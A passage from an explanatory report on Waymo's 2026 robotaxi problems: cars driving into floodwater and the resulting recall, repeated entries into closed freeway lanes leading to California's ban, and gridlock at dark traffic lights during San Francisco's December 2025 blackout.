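San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain that day, according to WMMO (2026). About two weeks earlier, floodwater had stranded another empty Waymo car near McCullough Avenue and Contour Drive, according to Clayton (2026), in *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service*. Waymo's account to NHTSA begins with 20 April and does not mention the earlier incident.

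### Why the car drove in

That account is NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted. On a road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour, the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo defined the defect as a risk that, on higher-speed roads, its cars may slow but not stop when they detect a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

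The perception system had detected the water. The car slowed, which suggests that the planner received the warning but responded too weakly. Detecting the water from further away would not have corrected that response. Perception was still partly to blame, because the word "potentially" indicates that the system wasn't sure how bad the water was. A confident estimate that it was deep might have made the car stop.

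Waymo described the defect as limited to higher-speed roads, which implies that its cars handled floodwater better on slow streets. It left the field for the cause blank, so it is not publicly known why the road's speed mattered or whether the faulty decision came from a learned network or a hand-written rule. One plausible reason for the difference is that stopping on a fast road is itself dangerous. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, that car travels 27 metres before braking at 40 miles an hour, compared with 17 metres at 25 miles an hour. Heavy rain also makes the stopped car harder to see and the road more slippery. A planner that accounted for these risks would be less likely to stop on a faster road.

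But this argument is weaker once the car has slowed down. The traffic behind has had to slow too, so stopping at the water's edge adds less risk than it would have at full speed, and driving slowly into deep water has little benefit. Slowing also gives remote assistance time to respond, but Waymo has not said whether the car requested help.

### Why depth is hard to judge

Water only a few tens of centimetres deeper than a harmless puddle can carry a car away, and none of a robotaxi's usual sensors measures depth directly. A camera records the surface, which may reflect the sky or look much like wet asphalt, and muddy water hides the road underneath. Lidar has trouble detecting even the surface. A laser pulse from a sensor two metres above the ground meets the road 40 metres ahead at an angle of about three degrees, and smooth water at that angle reflects most of the light away from the car.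 Radar waves reflect similarly. Ripples and mud return more of the signal, but it still comes mostly from the surface. Water that looks shallow can also hide stalled cars, washed-out pavement or a fast current, according to a wire story in the Miami Herald (2026).

A car could use a detailed map to work out how deep standing water is. Because the water is level, its greatest depth is the difference between the height of the road at the water's edge and at the bottom of the dip. The method fails if the map is inaccurate, the flood has washed the road away, or the water is flowing downhill. Waymo has not disclosed whether its cars do this. Human drivers often judge depth more crudely, by watching how far the water comes up the wheels of the car in front.

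There is little public research on the problem. In *FRED*, Malone, Demmel and Glaser (2026) describe what they believe is the first driving dataset aimed at water hazards that combines several kinds of sensor. They drove a car with cameras and lidar up to the water at five places around Brisbane, Australia, mostly after a major flood in early 2025, and returned months later when the roads were dry. Across most of the water, the lidar often returned no reliable points.

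They then tested existing methods for finding water in camera images. Each score was the area marked as water by both the method and the correct labels, as a percentage of the area marked by either. One network scored 87% at the site where the researchers had trained it, but only 7% to 31% at the other four. The best result for any method at an unfamiliar site was 43%. That network also missed most of the flooding at one site from a moderate distance, though it did reasonably well close up. Distance matters because a car braking firmly from 40 miles an hour, at 3.7 metres per second squared, needs about 43 metres to stop. The methods also mistook shadows and uneven road surfaces for water, which would make a robotaxi brake unnecessarily.

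These scores are weak evidence about Waymo, whose car detected the water in San Antonio. Some of the methods were designed for off-road terrain or flood monitoring, none of them used radar, and the test did not cover water depth. The scores do suggest that a network trained on one flood may not recognise another.

Cameras with polarising filters may be better at finding water. They can detect that light reflected off water is polarised, meaning that its waves tend to vibrate in one direction. *3D tracking of water hazards with polarized stereo cameras* (2017) describes a pair of such cameras that detected water more than 100 metres away, in tests covering about two kilometres of driving. That would be far enough for a car at 40 miles an hour to stop comfortably. The car would still have to work out how deep the water was.

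### The recall and the missing repair

The recall covered 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep all of them out of more of the conditions in which they might encounter a flooded, higher-speed road. Its Safety Board decided on the recall four days later.

Waymo described these limits as an interim remedy and said it was still developing the final one. In its earlier recalls, it had updated the software on every affected car before filing. This time, the cars still ran the software that had slowed for the flood and driven on, and Waymo relied on keeping them away from floods.

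NHTSA replied on 11 May in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Under the heading "Remedy Not Supplied", it told Waymo to describe the remedy in an amended report. That report does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. Waymo did submit an amended report on 2 July for its later recall over freeway construction zones, replacing a driving restriction with a software repair. Waymo may well have improved its flood software too, since it said in May that it was working on "additional software safeguards", but it has not formally told the regulator that the defect is fixed.

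### Atlanta a month later

More than two inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour on 20 May, a month after Waymo applied the interim remedy. An empty Waymo drove into a flooded street in Midtown and got stuck. According to Carscoops, it stayed there for about an hour, until the water went down and a human could drive it. Waymo told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC 2026) that this was the only car it had to recover in the city, and that "a handful" of others had been "temporarily waylaid".

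One of those others was carrying Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the same newspaper. What should have been a 20-minute trip took her two and a half hours, and the car got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and drove into a flooded church parking lot. A remote agent had to reverse it out.
- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road near Morehouse College at normal speed, jerked and stopped. It got itself out after five to ten minutes.
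- Under a bridge near Mechanicsville, other cars were getting through easily in the left lane. The Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and an agent had to reverse it again.

Only the last of these looks much like a misjudgment of depth. Near Morehouse College the car apparently did not slow down, so it may not have detected the water at all, which is a different fault from the one in the recall. In the parking lot, the car entered the water during a manoeuvre meant to make it safe. Knudsen said the agent reversed the car "manually", but Waymo had told the Senate that its remote staff only give advice. The agent may have suggested a path backwards that the car then drove by itself, which a passenger could hardly distinguish from manual control.

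The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* concluded that "the software patch didn't work". Waymo had filed only limits on where and when its cars drove, not a software patch for the defect, and the limits were aimed at higher-speed roads rather than places like a church parking lot. The criticism of the result is still fair, because the limits were meant to keep cars out of floods and several cars drove into one.

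Waymo said that the storm was fast and unpredicted, and that Atlanta flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. It said that such alerts are only one input to its weather monitoring. The other inputs evidently didn't give enough warning either.

### The weather pauses

Within a day Waymo had suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio. It had not carried passengers in San Antonio since the April accident. Some reports left out Austin, but Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* gives the total as five. That week the company also stopped freeway rides in four other markets because of trouble with construction zones.

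Atlanta's service came back after a week, and by then the other cities had theirs back too, according to a later AJC (2026) report. Waymo had suspended service for floods before the recall and did so again in the autumn:

| Start | Area | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flash flood warning | brief |
| April 2026 | San Antonio | Car swept into a creek | about five weeks |
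| 20 May 2026 | Atlanta | Cars stuck in floodwater | one week |
| 21 May 2026 | Austin, Dallas, Houston | Storm forecast | up to a week |
| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Flooded streets | at least the rest of the day |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast of storms and very high tides | – |

On 18 November Waymo again paused its service too late for some cars. At about 10:20 a.m. a Waymo stopped on Oak Street in San Francisco, in front of water spouting from manholes, and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). A passenger elsewhere in the city said that his car had pulled over about ten times in an hour and a half and that he could no longer reach Waymo's support. Waymo stopped the service at around 11 a.m. It said that it had tracked the storm in advance and had already reduced its fleet (The Machine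 Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026).

Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on a Monday, this time before the storms arrived. City officials had already asked people to avoid nonessential travel (KJLH, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026, republishing the ABC News story).

### Can a restriction count as a repair?

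The best argument for restricting the cars is that it can be done quickly. Waymo restricted its whole fleet on the day of the San Antonio accident, while correcting the school-bus defect took eight weeks. A restriction also avoids the risk of new driving software introducing a fault, as the August 2025 release did. Staying off the road in a severe storm is sensible for anyone. On the morning of the Oak Street incident, San Francisco's firefighters rescued two people from cars stuck in floodwater elsewhere in the city. Waymo can take all its cars off the road at once, which no city can do with its human drivers.

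Restrictions based on the map are probably more dependable than those based on the weather. Underpasses and low creek crossings tend to flood repeatedly, so a company can identify many of them in advance and route its cars around them whenever heavy rain is likely, which adds a few minutes to the trip.

The main weakness of a restriction is that it works only if the company knows roughly where and when flooding will occur. In Atlanta it did not know soon enough. The newspaper also asked how a Waymo would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no forecast would show, and the company did not answer. A pause also doesn't help cars that are already on the road when flooding begins, because they still have to finish their trips or find somewhere dry to stop. Outsiders can't check the limits because the recall report lists no rainfall thresholds or roads.

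Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the return to service in Atlanta premature. She wants regulators to make companies demonstrate safe driving in bad weather before they carry passengers, much as a person has to pass a driving test. Driving tests seldom include floods, but a learner who drove into standing water at normal speed would fail, and promising not to drive in the rain would not usually change the result.

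Restrictions are a reasonable stopgap and could be permanent for the worst storms, but the cars still need to recognise dangerous water and stay out of it. Making them stop for all water would not be an adequate fix. The Waymo on Oak Street did stop, and according to the woman who filmed it, it blocked the shallowest lane.

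## Closed freeway lanes in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and into the work zone beyond. The same thing happened five more times on 19 April. Road crews mark closures with signs and cones so that drivers will notice them, whereas floodwater is hard for sensors to judge. Even so, Waymo has had to recall its cars twice over closed freeway lanes, and California has barred them from its freeways since 11 November.

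Waymo's freeway service was only a few months old, having opened to paying passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025. Before that, Waymo had driven employees, journalists and other guests on freeways for more than a year. According to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, the company had tested the cars over millions of miles on public roads, closed courses and simulated roads. The freeway routes cut some Bay Area journeys by up to half. Aguilar Prieto reported that by November 2026 Waymo was also using freeways in Miami and Austin.

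The main events, as Waymo and California's DMV have described them, were these:

| Date in 2026 | Place | What the cars did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | Passed ramp-closure signs (one event) | Waymo began a review on 20 April |
| 19 April | Phoenix | Passed ramp-closure signs (five events) | Waymo restricted freeway driving for a time |
| 18 May | Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricted freeway driving from 19 May and filed recall 26E035 |
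| 1 October to 6 November | – | Entered closed lanes (eight events) | Waymo updated its software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Route 101 near Burlingame | Three cars entered a closure marked with cones | DMV order of 11 November; Waymo filed recall 26E086 |
| About 10 November | Interstate 280 | One car tried to pass a police traffic break | DMV order of 11 November |

### From ramp signs to cones

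The first recall report, which Waymo amended on 2 July, describes the Phoenix work zones as "pre-planned", so Waymo could have learned of them before any car arrived. A company committee began reviewing the six events on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced "operational mitigations", which included better awareness of closures. Waymo did not describe these measures further, but they probably involved marking known closures on the map and routing cars around them. This works only if Waymo has the correct location and hours for every closure.

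On 18 May seven cars in the Bay Area drove out of an open freeway lane, between the cones, and into closed lanes where construction was under way. On a road with a limit of 55 miles an hour, the federal manual on traffic signs recommends placing cones no more than 55 feet (17 metres) apart where the lane tapers off, and no more than 110 feet (34 metres) apart alongside the closed lane. A car about five metres long can pass between them without touching any, so software that only checks for collisions would not stop it.

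Elliot Slade was a passenger in one of the seven cars. He told reporters that the trouble started where "the lanes were kind of all merging", according to The Washington Times (2026). In a post that SFist (2026) reproduced, he wrote that the car "sped up to highway speeds through construction trucks" and that police chased it. Slade didn't give a measured speed, but his account matches Waymo's description of the defect, which was that a car could enter a work zone and "drive at speed" there.

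The system may have accelerated because it still treated the closed lane as an ordinary freeway lane. Closed lanes are often empty for long stretches, so it would have detected a clear road with a high speed limit and sped up. The car would then have been going fastest where people might be working on foot. A car braking at 3.7 metres per second squared needs about 114 metres to stop from 65 miles an hour, compared with 43 metres from 40.

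Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. It said publicly that it was working "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software" and did not mention a specific incident. On 8 June the company's Safety Board decided to recall the 3,871 cars with the fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. A letter from NHTSA (2026) dates Waymo's report to 12 June, but the first published version is dated 17 June.

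Phil Koopman, who had already questioned how Waymo's remote assistance worked, was harsher about the recall. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he argued that a company that put safety first would have started investigating on 11 April and had a procedure for quickly taking its cars out of service. Grounding every freeway car after a single missed sign would have been strict, since nobody was hurt, but Waymo didn't begin its review until after five more events. Later events also supported Koopman's criticism of quick fixes. The April measures let the cars back onto freeways before Waymo had established why they failed to recognise a closure. After 18 May, the company instead kept the restrictions in place until it could identify "the root causes".

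### Two causes, possibly acting together

Waymo attributed the defect to the cars failing to recognise the work zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. In Phoenix the reason was the first one, since according to the report the cars did not recognise the ramp signs. Waymo did not say how many of the seven Bay Area cars had each problem.

Closures are hard to recognise partly because they are marked mostly by symbols, such as signs and cones. When a temporary sign marks a ramp as closed, the lidar still detects a clear road and the car's stored map still shows the ramp as usable, so the system has to give the sign more weight than both. Cones also leave most of the lane open, like the three in front of the fallen limb, and a row of cones is even harder to recognise when a truck has knocked some over.

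The second cause is how the planner weighs risks against each other. Suppose, for illustration, that it assigns a penalty of 40 points to staying in the open lane close to a merging truck and 60 to crossing a line of cones. The car stays in the open lane. If the penalty for crossing the cones is only 30, the car moves into the closed lane, because the planner rates the empty space there as safer than the traffic. Waymo did not name the hazards that its cars were avoiding, but merging vehicles are a good candidate, since a lane closure squeezes traffic together where the cones begin, and this fits Slade's description of the merge.

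The two causes can also combine. If the system is only 50% sure that the lane is closed, it might count just half of the 60-point penalty, and the car would again cross the cones. Neither part would have failed completely, because perception detected a possible closure and the planner's weights would have been adequate if the warning had been stronger. The car in San Antonio likewise detected water that was "potentially" too deep and drove on slowly.

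An absolute ban on crossing cones would be a poor solution, because an empty closed lane may be the best place to go if a truck is about to hit the car, much as breaking the crossing gate was probably right in San Diego. But a car that escapes this way should then slow down and look for a way out, whereas Waymo's cars could carry on at speed. Waymo left the formal field for the cause blank and did not disclose whether learned networks or hand-written rules set the priorities.

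### The June repair

In the first version of its recall report, Waymo described the remedy in one vague sentence about software improvements and "additional operational protocols". The amended version lists four changes to the software and two to how Waymo runs the service.

The first software change directly addressed the failures in Phoenix by improving how the cars recognise freeway work zones. The second gave work zones more appropriate priority over other hazards. In the illustration above, this presumably means a higher penalty for crossing the cones.

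The third change makes a car slow down when it detects that it may be in a work zone. This is a sensible backup because it limits the harm if the first two fail. A car at 25 miles an hour has about a seventh of the kinetic energy that it has at 65, and it gives workers more time to get out of the way. The word "may" suggests that the car slows before the system is certain.

The fourth improved how the cars respond to emergency vehicles, again when a car detects that it may be in a work zone. Waymo did not explain why it added this, but police had reportedly chased Slade's car through a construction site, which would mean the car failed both to avoid the site and to stop for police.

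Waymo introduced better operational methods for identifying planned work zones and keeping cars out of them. It also made remote assistance staff better able to help cars that still entered one. As on city streets, that help comes too late to prevent a collision, but it can get a car out of a closure once the car has slowed or stopped.

Waymo began installing the new software on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and finished updating all its driverless cars on 29 June. Presumably only updated cars used freeways between 25 and 29 June. Freeway service resumed first in Phoenix, with Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area to follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. Waymo called the problem "an area of improvement" in a statement that Quartz (2026) published, and stressed that it had restricted freeway service voluntarily.

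### The incursions of October and November

Press accounts of the autumn events give different counts because some include only the incidents that the DMV named and others include everything in the second recall. The best source is Waymo's report for that recall, 26E086. It lists eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, as Rivers relates. That makes 11 in just under six weeks.

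*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The company finished its update for police hand signals on the same day, so both changes may have been part of one release. "Reduce exposure" suggests that the update was meant to keep cars away from closures rather than make them better at recognising one, but the phrase is too short to be sure.

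Three days later, three Waymos entered freeway lanes coned off for construction. These are almost certainly the three cars that the DMV said were on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* dates that incident to the same week and reports that the DMV connected it with the events of 18 May.

Waymo filed the second recall on 19 November. It covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation cars, whereas the first covered only the fifth generation. The increase may partly reflect a larger fleet and partly the addition of sixth-generation cars. Waymo told Claims Journal that a car might enter a closed lane and keep driving in it under "unusual circumstances", and that none of the events had caused a collision or an injury. The company was still working on a software remedy. As with the flood recall, the only protection in place was to keep the cars away from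 the hazard, and at the end of November Rivers reported no final fix.

Freeway closures are "unusual circumstances" for any single trip, since most freeway journeys don't pass one, but a fleet of thousands of cars will meet them constantly, especially at night. Outsiders can't tell how often the cars handled a closure correctly, because Waymo hasn't published how many closures they encountered or how many miles they drove on freeways.

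### The traffic break on Interstate 280

The other November incident involved a traffic break rather than cones. In a traffic break, a highway patrol car turns on its lights and weaves across all the lanes so that nobody can pass, slowing or stopping the traffic behind it. This opens a gap in the road ahead, where a crew can clear debris or set up a closure. California Highway Patrol officers were doing this on Interstate 280 when a Waymo tried to get past them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, according to Rivers. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that another driver filmed the incident and the video spread widely.

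According to Rivers, the incident happened a day after three Waymos entered a work zone, which would make the date 10 November. The 11 events counted in the recall report all happened earlier, so this incident does not seem to be one of them.

Nobody outside Waymo knows how the system classified the patrol car. It may have treated it as a slow vehicle swerving between lanes, which a cautious driver might well want to get away from. Or it may have recognised an emergency vehicle and followed the usual rule of moving right to let it through. Moving right on a freeway can put a car on the shoulder, and if it kept rolling forward, it would look as if it were trying to overtake. The DMV's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, worded this carefully, saying, according to KQED, that the car "appeared to attempt" to bypass the break.

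Either explanation would involve misunderstanding the patrol car's purpose. The patrol car was closing the whole road as it moved, and neither a map nor a list of planned construction could have shown this in advance. The June software may not have helped either, because its improved response to emergency vehicles applied when a car detected that it might be in a work zone, and there may have been no sign of one on Interstate 280.

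### California's order and Waymo's reply

The DMV restricted Waymo on 11 November, but the public learned of it only on 17 November. The order changed Waymo's permits to carry passengers and to test driverless cars, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It apparently did not change the permit for testing with a driver at the wheel. If so, Waymo can still collect data and test a repair on California freeways, as long as a person is ready to take over.

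The department found that driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active work zones with workers and equipment. It said the latest incursion happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions" after similar incidents. The department therefore based its finding partly on the failure of those earlier measures, as well as on the danger of any one incursion.

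Before the cars can return, Waymo must give the DMV sufficient evidence that they can safely detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The published accounts don't specify a required number of miles or a passing score. This lets the department judge the evidence on its merits, but makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the standard was high enough.

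The order applies only in California, but by 17 November Waymo had also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin "to evaluate our performance". Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, dates this pause to Wednesday 18 November, but ABC News and others had reported it the day before. Potter says the pause came days after the DMV's finding, so cars in the other states may have kept using freeways in the meantime with software that California considered an imminent hazard.

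Waymo replied that safety was the foundation of its work, that it was cooperating with the state, and that the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also cited its overall safety record, which is a separate matter from the risk of these incursions. The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the incursions were safe. If each of the 11 autumn events had carried a one in ten chance of a crash, which few people would accept where crews work on foot, there would still have been about a 31% chance of no crashes.

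### The 2026 rules and emergency no-entry zones

The order was an early use of the targeted restrictions that California's rules of 28 April 2026 allow. Without those rules, the department would have had to either suspend Waymo altogether or rely on the company to restrict itself, as it had in May.

The new rules also let police send the manufacturer a "Notice of AV Noncompliance" when a driverless car commits a traffic violation, since there is no driver to ticket. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from police and fire crews within 30 seconds, give them access to a manual override, and update their plans for working with them every year. Remote staff need suitable licences and training. Companies must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument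 with evidence that the vehicles and their operation are safe, and report more data, including hard braking and system failures. Some of the rules applied at once, and the state planned to phase in others over the following months.

The emergency no-entry zones implement the 2024 law passed after San Francisco complained about blocked fire crews. A local emergency official sends the company an electronic message marking out an area. Cars outside may not enter during the incident, and the company must direct any cars inside to leave within two minutes. If its cars break the restriction, the company's permit can be limited or suspended. In 2023 Cruise took 14 minutes on average to retrieve a stuck car, so the two-minute limit is demanding, although a physically trapped car can't leave.

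The main strength of such a zone is that it doesn't depend on what the car's sensors detect. If the car receives the boundary correctly, it stays out even if it would otherwise have driven past the cones or tape. San Francisco's firefighters could have used such a zone in 2023 to keep Cruise's cars away from fallen wires, once somebody had reported the wires.

But the zones would probably not have prevented the freeway incursions, because they are for emergencies and a planned lane closure on Route 101 is routine work. A traffic break is closer to an emergency, but it moves along the road and may last only a few minutes. A car at 65 miles an hour covers about 3.5 kilometres in the two minutes that the company has to respond, so it could reach the patrol car well before the message had any effect. Road authorities could send planned closures to companies in a similar electronic form, with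 the exact lane and hours. Crews would then have to report when they put down and picked up the cones, because otherwise the cars would get the warning too late if a closure started 20 minutes early.

### Why the first repair did not hold

Waymo has not publicly explained why its cars entered closed lanes again after the June repair, so the explanation below is an inference from the recall reports and the order of events.

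Judging by its wording, the June remedy's most likely weakness is that most of its protections work only after the car has detected a work zone. The car slows down and responds better to emergency vehicles when it detects that it may be in one. Giving work zones higher priority has no effect if the system hasn't detected them, and remote staff can act only when something alerts them. A single failure to recognize a work zone could therefore disable nearly all of these protections at once.

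The second recall offers some support for this. Wilkins quotes its description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. (Wilkins attributes the words to the DMV, but they appear to come from the recall report.) The phrase still includes recognition but, unlike the description of the first defect, does not mention other hazards. Perhaps the June update corrected the priorities and left the harder problem partly unsolved. This inference rests on only a few quoted words, however, and the full description may include more.

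Recognition would also be the hardest part for engineers to repair quickly. They can change a planner's priorities and test the change on recordings of the seven cars from 18 May. To improve recognition, they have to prepare for closures that no recording shows, with different signs, missing cones or unfamiliar trucks. A network retrained on the spring's failures may handle those scenes well and still miss a different layout in October. In May 2024, NHTSA had asked Waymo about cars driving into construction zones, so the general problem was at least two years old by the time of the June repair.

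A second possible explanation is that the June software worked for a while and something changed in the autumn. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June, and the events in the new recall begin on 1 October, 14 weeks later. This explanation assumes there were no incursions in between, but 1 October may only be the date from which Waymo began counting them in its review. A later release could have weakened the June software, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Waymo also expanded freeway service, and its recall came to include sixth-generation cars, which carry different sensors. A fix tuned on the older cars might have worked less well on the newer ones, but the public accounts don't show which generation the 11 cars belonged to.

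The quiet weeks may also have been luck, with no change behind them. The incursions came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on one day in November. As with the towed pickup in Phoenix, several cars may have made the same mistake at the same place, so these 15 incursions may have involved only a few closures. A fleet could then drive for weeks without meeting another closure of the kind its cars mishandle. Millions of freeway miles without an incursion would be weak evidence that the repair worked, unless they included many different closures.

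Waymo could give the DMV useful evidence by reporting how many closures its cars encountered, how varied they were, and how often the cars chose correctly before any map restriction applied or remote worker intervened. It could also test the cars on a track with closures that its engineers had not used in training, including ones with missing cones and a moving police car. The 6 November update had been on the road for only three days when three cars drove past the cones near Burlingame.

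## Dark traffic lights and gridlock in San Francisco

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 left hundreds of Waymos facing dark traffic lights on the same evening, whereas the freeway incursions of 2026 involved at most seven Waymos in a day. A fire at a substation owned by PG&E, the local electricity company, cut off 130,000 customers, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Waymo designs its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed such junctions thousands of times that day. But some cars also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that they could go, and waited in the road for an answer.

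### The evening of 20 December

The best records are two filings to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the city's transport agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters set out for the substation, where a Waymo is blocking traffic |
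| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power; city dispatchers begin phoning its emergency hotline |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests to remote assistance rise well above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way |
| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a burning building; a Waymo blocks Grant Avenue |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
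| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stopped driverless cars reach their peak |

Hundreds of traffic signals failed, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives a larger number, more than 7,000, but this is the number of successful crossings, so a junction that 50 cars crossed counts 50 times.

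Waymo at first kept the number of stopped cars confidential. At a CPUC conference on 9 January, its representative said only that the cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The judge then told companies to justify their confidentiality claims, in a ruling published by CPUC (2026), and Waymo voluntarily released some figures on 30 January.

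Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in at least 63 other cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA's summary mentions more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, and each car made about two on average.

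Waymo points out that some of these stops had ordinary causes, such as a stationary vehicle ahead. Even if all of them had happened at dark signals, there would have been fewer than 23 long stops for every 100 successful crossings. Waymo has not published how long the cars stayed stopped, which would matter more to an ambulance crew stuck behind one. Its managers declined to give the city's supervisors this information at a hearing on 2 March.

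### Ambulances, fire crews and a hotline on hold

City staff identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved several cars. In seven cases Waymos blocked Muni vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. The city thinks its count is too low because staff were too busy to write everything down. But it acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

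Three cases affected the fire department directly. At the substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to make room for crews arriving behind them. The ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. arrived 40 minutes late. On Grant Avenue, the first fire crew got through, but a Waymo blocked a later one. The city had already sent robotaxi companies two electronic messages telling them to avoid the area. A dispatcher who phoned Waymo about the car was still on hold 21 minutes after the first of those messages.

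Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times that afternoon and evening, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Meanwhile, the emergency call centre was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, the locations of blocked streets. He sent five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*.

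Waymo had some warning that its hotline might be inadequate. On 8 June 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency centre, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The problem was resolved only after the mayor sent a text.

Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals in the first hours. That is hard to reconcile with the Waymo at the substation and the hotline calls from about 3 p.m. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's emergency department, told the March hearing that problems started "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. The early cases may have been scattered and had other causes, but then the later backlog at remote assistance does not explain everything that went wrong.

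### Why the cars waited for an answer

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its driverless service, "out of an abundance of caution". They made sense for a small fleet. A car can mistake a working signal for a dark one, and drivers at a dark junction don't always take turns. A few seconds' delay while a person looks at the camera views is worth accepting to avoid a side-on crash.

At the dark signals, a car waited for the agent's reply, so a slow answer left it blocking the junction. Waymo's engineers evidently chose this behavior deliberately. A learned network's confidence score or a hand-written rule may have determined when a car was uncertain enough to request help, but Waymo has not disclosed which.

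A small example shows how quickly such a system can become overloaded. Every figure in this table is assumed:

| | Before 5 p.m. | 5:00 to 5:30 p.m. | After service stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Staff free to answer | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Minutes per request | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most requests they can answer per minute | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Change in the queue per minute | none | +5 | −10 |
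| Requests waiting at the end | 0 | 150 | 0, after 15 minutes |

Before 5 p.m. the staff have spare capacity and cars get an answer almost at once. Requests then rise by two-thirds, and within half an hour 150 cars are waiting. The next request will wait 7.5 minutes, because the staff clear 20 a minute. Five more agents would have prevented the queue, as would software that eliminated one request in five. The queue also outlasts the surge, which may be partly why complaints peaked after Waymo had suspended service. Another reason is that Waymo's cars still had to finish their trips and return to the depots through the same dark junctions.

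A real queue would eventually grow more slowly than this, because a waiting car doesn't reach another junction. But it also holds up the cars behind it, and some of those may need help too.

Judging by Waymo's published figures, a simple shortage of staff probably wasn't the whole problem. If each of the 7,000 crossings had needed one request, and half of them had fallen in a single hour, the cars would have sent 58 requests a minute. About 70 agents, the number on duty in February 2026, could have answered 140 a minute if each request took 30 seconds. So either the cars sent far more requests than they made crossings, or each answer took much longer than usual, or only some of the agents were available. Waymo has not published the number of requests.

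Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested another possibility shortly after the power cut. Companies may have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays much longer than a lack of staff alone would. For example, if agents take requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on cars that can't move until the car at the front of the line gets an answer. Smith noticed in pictures from that night that some robotaxis were blocking others, and thought a system that treats each car separately might have difficulty untangling them. He was speculating, but Waymo later told the supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems, which fits his suggestion.

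Philip Koopman told Fortune that the failure was in operational management rather than in the cars' software. The timing largely supports him. The surge came five hours after the first signals went dark, and Waymo knew by 3 p.m. that its own depots had lost power, yet it kept taking bookings until 5:55 p.m. Its managers told the supervisors that they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations and that PG&E's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. But the software was also partly responsible, because it kept a car in a junction until a person replied.

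### Where the remote assistants work

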